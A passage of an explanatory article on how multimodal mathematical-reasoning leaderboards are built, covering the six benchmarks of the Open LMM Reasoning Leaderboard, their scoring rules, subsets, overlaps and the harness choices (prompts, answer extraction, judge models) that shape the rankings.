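# Leaderboards for multimodal mathematical reasoning: how they are built and what their rankings show

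## What these leaderboards are and what a ranking claims

A leaderboard for multimodal mathematical reasoning is a public table that ranks AI models by how well they solve mathematics problems that come with a picture. The picture may be a geometry diagram, the graph of a function, a bar chart, a puzzle or a photograph. The models are large multimodal models (LMMs), such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The LMMs on these leaderboards take images and text and answer in text, and some papers call them vision-language models. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses "LMM" more broadly for models that take two or more kinds of input, which can include sound or video.

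Researchers were collecting geometry questions with diagrams before LMMs existed. GEOS, from 2015, had 55. The current style of ranking goes back to 2023, when Lu, Bansal and colleagues assembled *MathVista* from 6,141 problems, drawn from 28 older datasets and three new ones. The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4V, got 49.9% right, while people with at least a high-school education got 60.3%. MATH-Vision followed in early 2024 with problems from real competitions, and GPT-4V solved fewer than a quarter of them. Duan and colleagues later combined these two tests with four others in a single ranking, the Open LMM Reasoning Leaderboard. As of October 2026, LLM Reference's *MathVista* page has ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro in first place at 90.7%.

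### A visual mathematics problem

In an invented example, the text reads: "Triangle ABC has a right angle at B, and AB is 6 cm long. What is the area of the triangle in square centimetres?" A drawing next to the text shows the triangle with side AC, opposite the right angle, labelled "10 cm", a length that the text does not give.

Reading the figure means finding the label and seeing that it belongs to AC, not BC. Choosing the method means recognising that the area is half the product of the two sides that meet at the right angle, and that Pythagoras' theorem gives the missing one. The calculation is then BC = √(10² − 6²) = √64 = 8, which gives an area of ½ × 6 × 8 = 24.

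Now suppose a model answers 30. It may have attached the 10 to BC and worked out ½ × 6 × 10, which is a reading error. Or it may have read the label correctly but used the longest side as the height, which is an error of method. *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work slightly differently, into perception (extracting facts from the image), alignment (tying those facts to symbols) and reasoning. It points out that a score based only on final answers cannot show which stage failed or distinguish a sound solution from a lucky guess.

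A lucky guess is quite likely here. The 6-8-10 triangle is one of the most familiar right triangles in school mathematics, so a model that received no drawing could assume those side lengths, answer 24 and earn full credit.

### Benchmarks, suites and the software that runs them

The triangle problem, together with its drawing and its reference answer of 24, is an *item*. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with reference answers and a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, adds a third element, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The paper's example is GSM8K, a well-known text-only benchmark. Its items are grade-school word problems, its scoring rule is an exact match with the reference answer, and its target is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Anyone can inspect the items and the scoring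 rule, but it takes an argument to show that they measure the target.

A leaderboard normally shows only a benchmark score for each model, a single percentage that summarizes a grid of right and wrong answers. Stanford AIMS's *MathVista MINI* page publishes one such grid, with 1,000 items, 263 models and 253,207 responses.

Those 1,000 items are MathVista's *testmini*, an official subset. Lu and colleagues intended it for developing models and for teams with little computing power, and sampled it to resemble the whole. They kept the answers to the other 5,141 items private to keep them out of training data. Many teams report only the small set. Others mix subsets within one table, and the column headings may not show this. Two papers on training methods, *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) and *H-OPD* (2026), both score MathVista on testmini. For MATH-Vision, *Are We Rewarding the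 Wrong Module?* uses all 3,040 problems, while *H-OPD* uses a subset of 304.

A *suite* is the group of benchmarks that a leaderboard combines. An *evaluation harness* is the software that sends each item to a model, collects the response, extracts the final answer and scores it. VLMEvalKit, the harness that Duan and colleagues describe, supports more than 450 model configurations and more than 330 benchmarks. The harness matters because it sets many details that the benchmark leaves open. *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of harnesses, lists prompt templates, answer parsers and metrics among these details, and argues that harnesses now determine what a score means.

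*Validity* is how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score, so it depends on the conclusion as well as the test. The same score of 80% could be good evidence that a model can do school geometry but weak evidence that it could help an engineer with a site plan.

### Where the rankings appear

Many benchmarks have their own ranking page. MATH-Vision's *Measuring Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* page is typical. Teams email their results to the maintainers, and each row has a date and a link to a source. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with 73.3% and GPT-5 is second with 72.0%. The columns for 16 branches of mathematics are empty for the top eight models, so readers cannot see in which branches the leading models differ. The page also lists human performance at 68.82%, but that figure is for the testmini subset and the models' figures are for the full test, so the comparison is only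 approximate.

The amount of checking depends on the leaderboard's rules. For the testmini ranking on MathVista's own leaderboard, teams submit their model's responses along with scores they have calculated themselves. For the larger test set, whose answers are private, teams submit only the responses, and the maintainers score them.

On evaluation platforms, by contrast, one group runs many models through one harness. OpenCompass, a project that builds evaluation software, benchmarks and leaderboards, does this with VLMEvalKit, and its Open LMM Reasoning Leaderboard is the running example below. The table published by Duan and colleagues covers models up to November 21, 2025. ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL leads it with an average of 73.3 over six benchmarks, ahead of GPT-5 at 72.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 72.5. A shared harness removes many accidental differences between models, but its results can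 still disagree with other sources. On MATH-Vision, this table has GPT-5 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 72.0 to 69.1, while the benchmark's own page ranks them in the opposite order. Platforms also need time and money to run each new model, and this table includes no models from 2026.

The first scores for the newest models usually come from their developers, who publish a report with a comparison table when they release a model. Academic papers on training methods contain similar tables. The 90.7% for Seed2.1-Pro comes from the table in ByteDance's model card, and ByteDance ran the evaluation itself. Developers know best how to run their models and often document the settings, but they also choose the benchmarks, subsets and rival models, and they have an interest in the outcome.

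Some websites run no tests and copy scores from elsewhere. They are convenient and often appear high in search results, but their rankings can combine scores produced under different conditions. LLM Stats' *MathVista* page ranks 36 models, with OpenAI's o3 first at 86.8%. It counts 34 of the results as self-reported and none as verified. LLM Stats' *MathVista-Mini* page ranks 23 models, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 first at 90.1%, and again none of the results is verified. Both pages refer to the same MathVista paper. AI Stats does name the source of its 89.8% score for Seed 2.0 Pro, which is the developer's own benchmark table. Copying can also produce obvious errors. Wizwand lists MathVista under many different task names, each with its own best result, and one of those results is 229.2, which cannot be a percentage of correct answers.

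### What a reader may conclude from a rank

In the November 2025 table, Seed1.5-VL is 0.4 points ahead of GPT-5. A reader might draw any of four conclusions from that, and each is stronger than the one before it:

1. Seed1.5-VL scored higher on these items under these settings.
2. It would also score higher on new items of the same kind.
3. It is better at visual mathematics.
4. It will be more useful to someone who has such problems to solve.

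The claim about these items and settings is close to a plain report of what happened, but it holds only if both models faced the same items, with comparable prompts and the same room to write out a solution. The harness must also have extracted their final answers correctly, and the reference answers must be right. An average over several benchmarks depends on how the leaderboard combines them. GPT-5 has the higher score on three of the six, so a different weighting could put it first.

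Extending a ranking to new questions introduces chance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, applies the distinction to 22 language models on three common text benchmarks. The margins of error are wider for generalized accuracy because they allow for the possibility that another draw of questions would have suited a different model. On one of the benchmarks, some pairs of models may differ reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim about new questions therefore needs a standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, and a gap between models that is large relative to it. Bean and colleagues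 found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

A standard error is not enough if the items are a poor sample. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark that reuses questions from a no-calculator exam. The examiners will have chosen numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so the score would not predict how a model performs on larger ones. The items must also be new to the model, because if they were in its training data, a high score may partly reflect memory.

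Calling one model better at visual mathematics means inferring an ability from answers to a set of questions. Psychologists faced this problem long ago with tests of personality, which nobody can observe directly, and they use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered some evidence that their test measured its target.

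For visual mathematics, that evidence would have to show that models need the image, as they should in the triangle problem but may not. It would also have to show that correct answers mostly come from correct steps and that the ranking holds after small changes to the numbers or the drawing. It would help if separate tests of the same ability ranked the models in roughly the same order. The items would also need to cover the subject, because a model could be excellent at competition geometry and poor at reading charts. The claim that such a model is "better at visual mathematics" would need qualifying before it could be judged true or false.

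A leaderboard score is weakest as evidence of usefulness, which depends on who is using the model and for what. A teacher who wants worked solutions for a class needs correct steps and clear explanations, and a benchmark that scores only final answers measures neither. Someone who photographs a crumpled worksheet needs a model that can read poor images. Price, speed and giving the same answer on repeated attempts also matter. A trial with real users and tasks would test usefulness directly, for instance by comparing how much pupils learn with each of two models. Benchmarks rarely come close to this. Fewer than 10% of those in the review by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks.

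NIST takes a similar position in its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, announced in January 2026. The draft recommends automated benchmarks as a common tool, particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov, it also advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to stretch results beyond a benchmark's intended scope. In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton cited field reports of a gap between how AI agents perform on benchmarks and how they perform in actual use. Their own study of 14 models, with more than 500 benchmark runs, supports those reports, though they call it preliminary. Because the study concerns agents, it is only indirect evidence about visual mathematics, but it gives a reason to ask for a trial before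 choosing a model because of a 0.4-point lead.

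## The six tests in one widely used leaderboard

The Open LMM Reasoning Leaderboard gives each model six percentages and ranks the models by their plain average. These are the top four models in the November 2025 table from Duan and colleagues:

| Model | MathVista | MATH-Vision | MathVerse | DynaMath | We-Math | LogicVista | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.5-VL | 86.8 | 67.3 | 79.3 | 56.1 | 77.5 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
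| GPT-5 | 81.9 | 72.0 | 81.2 | 60.9 | 71.1 | 70.0 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 69.1 | 76.9 | 56.3 | 78.0 | 73.8 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.2 | 69.9 | 74.4 | 56.5 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 70.1 |

Newer models have superseded all four. Another table in the same report, which runs to February 2026 and covers different tests, includes Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Seed 2.0 Pro and GPT-5.4. The November table is still worth studying because it gives all six scores for every model from a single harness.

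The six benchmark columns do not all report the same measure. MathVista's column gives the share of questions a model answered correctly, while DynaMath's almost certainly gives the share of problems a model answered correctly in all ten versions. Seed1.5-VL's scores of 86.8 on MathVista and 56.1 on DynaMath are therefore weak evidence about which test has the harder questions.

### How the maintainers chose the suite

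Duan and colleagues explain their choice briefly. They say that reasoning had become a focus of attention, so they compiled "several widely recognized" benchmarks designed for reasoning tasks. They describe these as mostly mathematical problems and puzzles, in areas such as geometry, algebra and logic, but give no criteria for choosing the tests. By contrast, they assign each of the eight tests in their general-purpose leaderboard a role, such as diagram understanding or hallucination. That leaderboard also includes MathVista, as its only test of mathematics.

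The six tests are still closely related. MathVista came out in October 2023, and the other five followed in 2024. Each of the five later papers identifies a weakness in earlier tests, including MathVista, and proposes a remedy. The leaderboard's average therefore gives MathVista, an influential test, the same weight as each of the five tests meant to improve on it.

### MathVista and MATH-Vision

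Lu and colleagues built MathVista to cover many kinds of task and picture in a single test, because existing datasets tended to cover only one, such as word problems or bar charts. They drew on 28 existing sources. Nine were about mathematics and supplied 2,666 items. The other 19 were general collections of questions about images. To find the mathematical questions in them, the team first ran an automatic filter that selected questions with numerical answers or quantity words. Three annotators then judged whether each of the 4,949 candidates involved mathematical reasoning, and the majority decided. After the team capped each source at 400 items, 2,739 remained.

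The team also wrote three new datasets to fill gaps. IQTest has 228 questions on puzzle figures, FunctionQA has 400 on graphs of functions, and PaperQA has 107 on figures from research papers. These add up to 735, but the paper gives 736, the number needed to reach the overall total of 6,141 questions. Of all the questions, 55% are multiple-choice, and the rest require a whole number, a decimal or a list. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

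In *MathVerse*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) object to this breadth, arguing that 19 of the 28 sources are peripheral tasks that use photographs, statistical plots and charts and do not directly test mathematical skill. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the test is for. Reading a number off a chart is a common use of mathematics outside school, but doing it well is weak evidence that a model can do geometry.

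Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with MATH-Vision Dataset*, instead criticized existing tests for covering too few subjects with too little variety. Models had also begun to pass the human score on MathVista. The team collected 3,040 problems from 19 mathematics competitions for 12 school grades, and sorted them into 16 subjects and five levels of difficulty. The subjects include topology, graph theory and descriptive geometry as well as arithmetic and algebra. Annotators cross-checked the problems to make sure each had a single correct answer. Of the problems, 1,532 are open-ended and 1,508 are multiple-choice, and the score is again plain accuracy.

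Competition problems do not always involve advanced mathematics. The MATH-Vision page shows three questions from elementary school tests that the leading LMMs on MathVista at the time failed to solve. Competition questions for young children often depend on seeing how shapes fit together, which formulas do little to help with.

### MathVerse and the six versions of a problem

Zhang and colleagues suspected that models were solving visual problems mainly by reading the text. In many textbook questions, the text repeats what the drawing shows, so a model can ignore the drawing. They built MathVerse to control how much information a model can get from the text and how much from the drawing.

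MathVerse began with 2,612 high-school problems: 1,746 in plane geometry, 534 on functions and 332 in solid geometry. By design, it excludes the charts, tables and puzzles found in MathVista, as well as university topics such as calculus. Three older datasets supplied 1,376 problems: 750 from GeoQA, 507 from Geometry3K and 119 from GEOS. The figure of 55 given earlier for GEOS must count a smaller set of its problems. The other 1,236 problems came from public question sites, including IXL and Mathspace. About 62% of all the problems are multiple-choice.

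Annotators then sorted the information in each problem into three kinds. *Descriptive information* is what anyone can see at a glance, such as the presence of a triangle. An *implicit property* takes a closer look, such as two lines being parallel or an angle being a right angle. An *essential condition* is a measurement or formula without which nobody could solve the problem, such as the length of a side. By moving these pieces around, the annotators made six versions of every problem:

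| Version | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | description, properties, measurements, question | drawing |
| Text-lite | properties, measurements, question | drawing |
| Text-only | description, properties, measurements, question | no image |
| Vision-intensive | measurements, question | drawing |
| Vision-dominant | properties, question | drawing with measurements |
| Vision-only | almost nothing | drawing with measurements, properties and question |

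For the triangle problem from the previous section, the text-dominant version would describe triangle ABC, state that the angle at B is a right angle, give both lengths and ask for the area. The text-lite version would drop the description. The vision-intensive version would also drop the right angle, so a model would have to get it from the drawing. The vision-dominant version would mention the right angle in the text again, but the lengths 6 and 10 would appear only as labels on the sides.

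For the vision-only version, the annotators print the remaining text onto the picture, so the model receives one image, like a pupil's photograph of a textbook page. Zhang and colleagues consider this version the closest to real use, since photographing a problem is usually easier than typing it out. It is also the most demanding, because the model has to read the question, the labels and the figure from the same image.

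The benchmark has 2,612 problems, each in six versions, for a total of 15,672 test samples, although one passage in the paper gives the total as 20,000. All the results in the paper come from the testmini subset, which has 788 problems and 4,728 samples. The paper's overall score is the average over five versions and excludes the text-only version.

MathVerse also has an optional way of giving credit for working. GPT-4 picks out the key steps in a model's response, and GPT-4V marks each step as right or wrong. The score for a response is then

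Score = 0.7 × (share of key steps that are correct) + 0.3 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0).

A response with three of four key steps correct but a wrong final answer would score 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.53, compared with zero under ordinary accuracy. In the paper's results, GPT-4V scores 54.4% with credit for steps and 39.4% on final answers alone. Anyone comparing MathVerse scores from different sources therefore needs to know the scoring rule as well as the version.

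### DynaMath and worst-case accuracy

*DynaMath* changes the problem itself, whereas MathVerse changes only where the information appears. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024) had noticed that GPT-4o could succeed on one form of a simple question and fail repeatedly on another. One of their examples shows the graph of f(x) = |x − a|, a V shape with its corner at x = a, and asks whether the function is differentiable at x = 0. The answer is no when the corner is at 0 and yes when it is anywhere else. In most of the variants with the corner elsewhere, GPT-4o still placed it at 0 and gave the wrong answer. A benchmark with only one version of the question would not have shown this pattern.

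DynaMath consists of 501 *seed* problems, each written as a short Python program. Each time the program runs, it picks new values, works out the correct answer and, for 470 of the seeds, draws a new picture. The other 31 keep a fixed image and change only the text. Depending on the seed, the program may vary the numbers, the shape of a figure, the type of function, the colours or the layout of a network. Zou and colleagues generated ten variants of each seed for their evaluation, 5,010 questions in total. About 59% of the seeds have numerical answers, 35% are multiple-choice and 6% take other free-form answers.

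With ten variants per seed, there are two natural ways to compute a score. Let r(i, j) be 1 if the model answers variant j of seed i correctly, and 0 if it does not. Then

Average-case accuracy = (1/501) Σᵢ (1/10) Σⱼ r(i, j)

Worst-case accuracy = (1/501) Σᵢ minⱼ r(i, j)

Average-case accuracy is the share of correct answers over all 5,010 questions. The worst-case formula takes the minimum over a seed's ten variants, which is 1 if the model gets all ten right and 0 otherwise.

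This makes worst-case accuracy much stricter than average-case accuracy. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each variant correctly, independently of the others, its average-case accuracy will be about 90%. Its chance of getting all ten variants of a seed right is 0.9¹⁰, so its worst-case accuracy will be only about 35%.

Real errors tend to cluster on particular seeds, and this clustering strongly affects worst-case accuracy. A model that fails every variant of 50 seeds and solves every variant of the rest scores 90% on both average and worst-case accuracy. A model that makes exactly one mistake on every seed also averages 90%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o averaged 63.7% and scored 34.7% in the worst case. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently, its worst-case score would have been about 1%. GPT-4o could evidently solve a sizeable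 group of problems reliably, while its success on a larger group depended on the variant.

Zou and colleagues wanted relatively easy questions with many variants, about as hard as those in MathVista and MathVerse, and 55% of the seed questions are at high-school level. A low worst-case score can therefore come from occasional errors on problems that the model usually solves.

### We-Math and its sub-problems

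Qiao, Tan and colleagues (2024) asked in *We-Math* whether a correct final answer shows that a model can reason through the problem, and whether a wrong one shows that it lacks the basic knowledge. They break a problem into its parts and test the model on each part separately.

The roughly 6,500 problems come from mathematics websites, and each is labelled with the textbook concepts it requires, from a list of 67. A problem that needs two concepts counts as a two-step problem. The paper reports results on a testmini set of 1,740 problems, of which 1,215 are one-step, 360 two-step and 165 three-step. Every one-step problem appears to be a step from one of the 525 longer problems, since those have 2 × 360 + 3 × 165 = 1,215 steps in total.

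The triangle problem would divide into two sub-problems. In the first, the model is given the lengths 6 and 10 and has to find the length of BC. In the second, it is given BC = 8 and has to find the area. It also has to solve the original problem without help. Every item is multiple-choice, with an extra "uncertain" option meant to discourage models from working backwards from the choices.

Each of the 525 composite problems then falls into one of four classes:

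| | Composite problem right | Composite problem wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All sub-problems right | Complete mastery (CM) | Inadequate generalization (IG) |
| At least one sub-problem wrong | Rote memorization (RM) | Insufficient knowledge (IK) |

Qiao and colleagues regard inadequate generalization as a better result than insufficient knowledge, because the model has the pieces and only fails to put them together. Their overall score gives it half credit:

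Score = (number of CM + 0.5 × number of IG) / (total number of composite problems)

Rote memorization scores zero, even though the model got the composite problem right. The reasoning is that anyone who can really find the area must be able to find the missing side first. But the test does not establish that the model memorized the answer. It may have guessed the right letter, or known how to do the sub-problem and slipped. Because models are unstable in this way, the test has two scoring rules. Under the strict rule, any wrong sub-problem rules out complete mastery. Under the loose rule, a two-step problem still counts as complete mastery if the model solves the composite and one of the two sub-problems.

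GPT-4o's score depends heavily on the rule. Under both rules, it had 80 cases of inadequate generalization and 164 of insufficient knowledge. Under the strict rule, it had 185 cases of complete mastery and 96 of rote memorization, for a score of (185 + 40) / 525, or 42.9%. The loose rule counts 93 of those 96 cases as complete mastery, which raises the score to (278 + 40) / 525, or 60.6%.

Chance alone can produce such a gap. Suppose a model has memorized nothing and answers each question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. On a test of only two-step problems, it solves both sub-problems and the composite in 0.9³ = 72.9% of cases. In another 8.1%, it solves both sub-problems but misses the composite, which earns half credit, so its strict score is about 77%. The loose rule also gives full credit for the 16.2% of cases in which it misses one sub-problem but solves the composite,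 which raises the score to about 93%.

### LogicVista, a test of logic

LogicVista differs from the other five tests because it covers general logical reasoning with images. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) created it partly because MathVista was limited to mathematical reasoning. Over three months, five annotators collected 448 multiple-choice questions from intelligence tests that require a licence, registration or payment, and recorded an explanation for each correct answer. The score is the share of questions answered correctly.

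The questions fall into five groups:

- 107 inductive questions, such as choosing the next figure in a sequence
- 95 numerical questions, which involve reading and solving arithmetic problems in an image
- 93 deductive questions, which apply a general rule to a particular case
- 79 spatial questions, such as picturing an unfolded box once someone has folded it
- 74 mechanical questions, such as working out which way a set of gears will turn

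Only the numerical group, 21% of the total, is plainly mathematics. Spatial questions overlap with geometry, and some mechanical ones involve equations, but a person could do very well on the whole test without knowing much mathematics. A paper on training methods, *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), lists LogicVista under vision-dependent reasoning and describes it as a test of logic.

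OpenCompass describes its leaderboard as a display of reasoning capabilities, so LogicVista fits the stated purpose. Its inclusion is a problem if readers treat the average as a mathematics score. LogicVista makes up a sixth of the average, and nearly four-fifths of its questions are outside the numerical group, so about 13% of the average depends on questions that are mostly not mathematical. MathVista's IQTest items also include some puzzles of this kind.

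### Problems that the tests share

Six teams built the six tests, but some of the material has the same origin, so the tests are not fully separate samples of what a model can do. DynaMath has the clearest overlap. Zou and colleagues adapted 107 of its 501 seed questions from MathVista and 27 from MATH-Vision, or 27% in total.

The tests may also share geometry problems, because there are few large collections of geometry problems with diagrams and benchmark builders keep reusing them. More than half of MathVerse comes from GeoQA, Geometry3K and GEOS. MathVista draws on four existing geometry datasets. A copy of it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, lists GeoQA+, an enlarged version of GeoQA, as the source of one problem in the testmini subset. The problem is to find the area of the largest square in a diagram of a "Pythagoras tree", which is made of squares and right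 triangles.

Benchmarks that share a source can still contain different questions. DynaMath's programs replace the numbers and usually the drawing, and MathVerse's annotators rewrote the text. Two benchmarks may also have taken different problems from the same dataset. Even so, a model that has learned the style of GeoQA's diagrams could score higher on both MathVista and MathVerse, and the average would count that strength twice. Agreement between these tests is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between tests that share no sources.

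### Which items and rules the leaderboard uses

The column headings in the November table give only the names of the benchmarks. For most of them, however, simple arithmetic can narrow down what the leaderboard scores. On a test with few items, only certain percentages are possible. Each item in a 304-item test is worth about 0.33 points, so a model can score 67.1% or 67.4% but never 67.3%. If each score comes from one run in which all items count equally, the ten models in the full table are consistent with the following:

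| Benchmark | Full size | What the leaderboard's scores fit |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 6,141 items | the testmini of 1,000 |
| MATH-Vision | 3,040 items | the full set |
| MathVerse | 2,612 problems in six versions | one version of the 788 testmini problems |
| DynaMath | 501 seeds with ten variants each | worst-case accuracy on 501 seeds |
| We-Math | about 6,500 items | several possible rules |
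| LogicVista | 448 items | 447 items |

The evidence for MathVista is more direct. Duan and colleagues state that their general-purpose leaderboard uses the testmini set, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini have exactly the same MathVista scores on both leaderboards. The answers to the larger set are private in any case.

On MATH-Vision, Seed1.5-VL's 67.3 and GPT-5-mini's 69.9 are both impossible with the 304-item subset that *H-OPD* uses, so the leaderboard probably uses the full set. On LogicVista, none of the top four scores is possible with 448 items, but all ten scores in the table are possible with 447, so the harness seems to leave out one item. This hardly affects the scores, but it shows that a benchmark can change slightly between its paper and a leaderboard.

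The evidence on MathVerse is weaker. All ten scores are possible on a single version with 788 problems, whereas an average over five versions could take almost any value. But ten arbitrary scores would also all be possible on 788 problems about one time in ten, and the version can't be identified from the arithmetic. The version matters because a score on the vision-only one means something quite different from a score on the text-dominant one.

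The evidence is much clearer for DynaMath, whose scores appear to be calculated over its 501 seeds rather than averaged over all 5,010 questions. Each seed is worth slightly less than 0.2 points, so every possible score between 25% and 75% has an odd last digit when rounded to one decimal place. All ten DynaMath scores in the table end in an odd digit, which would have about a one in a thousand chance of happening if they were averages over 5,010 questions. The scores could also come from a single variant of each seed, but that is implausible because GPT-5's 60.9% would then be below the 63.7% that the much older GPT-4o averaged in 2024.

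Much of DynaMath's difficulty comes from the worst-case rule, which requires a model to answer all ten variants of a seed question correctly. A model with GPT-5's score could have answered as many as 96% of the individual questions correctly, if it missed just one variant of each seed it lost. Duan and colleagues note that only a few leading models exceed 50% on DynaMath and take this as a sign of how hard multi-step mathematical reasoning is, but the low scores also reflect the scoring rule.

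It is unclear which scoring method the We-Math column uses, because scores between 71% and 78% could come from the strict rule, the loose rule or plain accuracy on all 1,740 items. Models in the column can still be compared with each other if the harness treated them all alike. But the level of their scores is hard to interpret, since GPT-4o scored almost 18 points higher under the loose rule than under the strict one. Plain accuracy would also give more weight to one-step problems, which make up 70% of the items.

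## How a model's response becomes a score

An LMM answers a mathematics problem in ordinary writing, sometimes thousands of words of it, while a leaderboard needs a right or a wrong. The evaluation harness makes the conversion. Suppose a benchmark contains the triangle problem from the first section as a multiple-choice item with four options: A is 24, B is 30, C is 40 and D is 48. In VLMEvalKit, as Duan and colleagues describe it, the item is one line in a table file. The line holds an index number, the question, the options, the reference answer (the letter A) and the drawing in encoded form. The software then works through six steps:

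1. It builds a prompt from the line.
2. It sends the prompt and the drawing to the model.
3. It saves the model's response.
4. It looks for a final answer in the response.
5. It compares that answer with the reference.
6. It records a hit or a miss.

For most benchmarks, the score is the share of responses marked correct. Every step of scoring involves choices, and several of them can change a score by more than the 0.4 points separating the top two models in the November 2025 table.

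### The prompt and the image

According to VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart*, the default prompt for a multiple-choice item consists of a hint (if the dataset has one), the question, the lettered options and a closing request to select the correct answer. It includes no instruction to reason first or to put the answer in a particular place.

Developers can replace the benchmark's default prompt with one written for their model. Qwen2-VL and InternVL, two families of open models, have extensive prompts of this kind. There is a reasonable case for allowing them, since a model trained on one wording may do badly with another for reasons unrelated to mathematics, and users will often follow the developer's advice. But models in the same table may then have been given different instructions.

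Prompts for the same benchmark item can differ substantially. EvalScope, another harness, publishes a sample item from the MathVerse benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that comes with two ready-made prompts. The model is told to give only the option letter in the first, and its reasoning followed by the letter in the second. EvalScope adds its own wording, so a third version is also in use.

Image size is a less visible setting. For Alibaba's Qwen-VL models, VLMEvalKit sets a minimum of about 1.0 million pixels per image and a maximum of 12.8 million. Alibaba's demonstration uses limits of 0.2 million and 1.0 million, so VLMEvalKit's minimum is about the same as the demonstration's maximum. VLMEvalKit's maintainers note that the higher limits help with tasks such as reading documents, and they explain how to restore Alibaba's official limits.

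In the triangle problem, resolution matters if the "10 cm" label is too small to read. The evidence suggests that raising the resolution soon stops helping with mathematics. In *MMFineReason*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small LMMs on a large set of problems they had built and found that very high resolutions helped little on reasoning tasks, although general vision tasks still needed them.

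### Finding the final answer

Suppose the model ends its solution to the triangle problem with "BC is 8 cm, so the area is 24 square centimetres." The answer is right, but the response contains no option letter. VLMEvalKit first tries *exact matching*, which searches the response for an option's label or text. Here it could find "24" and match the response to that option.

Other responses are harder to score. A model may write that the area is "24, not 30", which contains the text of two options. In geometry problems, A, B and C are also the names of corners, so a crude search for a capital letter could find "the right angle at B" and record option B.

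When exact matching fails, VLMEvalKit gives the response and the options to a second language model, which picks the option closest in meaning. A model used this way is called an *extractor*, or a *judge* if it also decides whether the answer is correct. The default is one of OpenAI's GPT models, which requires an access key. Without a key, VLMEvalKit uses only exact matching, so the same command can grade responses differently depending on whether the user has a key.

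Exact matching works only for multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The harness scores open-ended questions the way each benchmark does, often with a judge model. A copy of VLMEvalKit that a user posted on Hugging Face includes *eval_only.py*, a script for rescoring saved responses that assigns OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge for all six reasoning tests. This is weak evidence of which judge the leaderboard uses, since users can change the script. If the leaderboard also uses GPT-4o-mini, its judge is much worse at math than the top-ranked models, but it may still be adequate because comparing two final answers is easier than finding one.

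A change in the extractor can raise scores when no model has changed. In August 2025, VLMEvalKit's maintainers revised the matching code so that more responses went to the language model. *A Toolkit for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models* reports that this led to a "slight" improvement on multiple-choice benchmarks, but gives no figure. The old rules had probably missed some correct answers. An extractor can also err in a model's favour by choosing the nearest option when a response gives no final answer.

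### Equivalent answers, units and rounding

If the triangle problem has no answer options and the reference answer is 24, responses might end in "24", "24.0", "24 cm²" or "½ × 6 × 8". A character-by-character comparison accepts only the first.

Better rules fix many of these scoring errors. *VisConf* (Usman, Ayub and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing the best of several responses, uses rules to score MathVista. Its prompt instructs the model to put the final answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command, and its code takes the last box in the response. The code matches the text of an option to its letter and can compare fractions with decimals. If there is no box, it looks for familiar patterns in the last sentence and the last line. If it still finds no answer, it labels the response "no answer".

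Rules take little compute and always score the same answer the same way, and anyone can read them to see why an answer failed. But they can misjudge an answer written in a form the programmer did not foresee. For instance, √2/2 and 1/√2 are equal, but a program has to do some mathematics to establish that.

Because answers may be rounded, a benchmark has to set a tolerance for numerical error. If the reference answer is 0.71, a 1% tolerance accepts 0.707 and rejects 0.7, while a 2% tolerance accepts both. The same 2% would be too loose for a counting question, where it would accept 99 for 100.

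Units can complicate scoring whether they appear in the model's answer or the reference answer. Lin and colleagues used a language model to extract reference answers from worked solutions for their training set. They instructed it to copy a boxed answer exactly, with its units, but to drop the units from an unboxed one. The same solution could therefore produce "24 cm²" or "24", depending on whether the answer was boxed. This did little harm because they compared answers by meaning, but exact matching would have marked some correct answers wrong.

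### Judges that are too lenient or too strict

A judge model can recognise that "½ × 6 × 8" equals 24 without a rule for it, but it can also make mistakes that a rule would not. A lenient judge may accept a response that offers both 24 and 30, or overlook a wrong unit, while a strict one may reject a correct answer because of something else in the response.

The judge's instructions affect which solutions it accepts. When Lin and colleagues checked solutions for their training set, they told the judge to focus on meaning and final results, but also to reject an answer for "any factual mistake" or for missing reasoning that the question required. Under those instructions, a solution that reached the correct answer of 24 despite a mistake in an earlier step could fail, though it would pass if the judge compared only the final numbers.

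Simple algebra shows what judge errors do to a ranking. Let p be the true share of correct answers, s the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and l the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

Observed score = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)l

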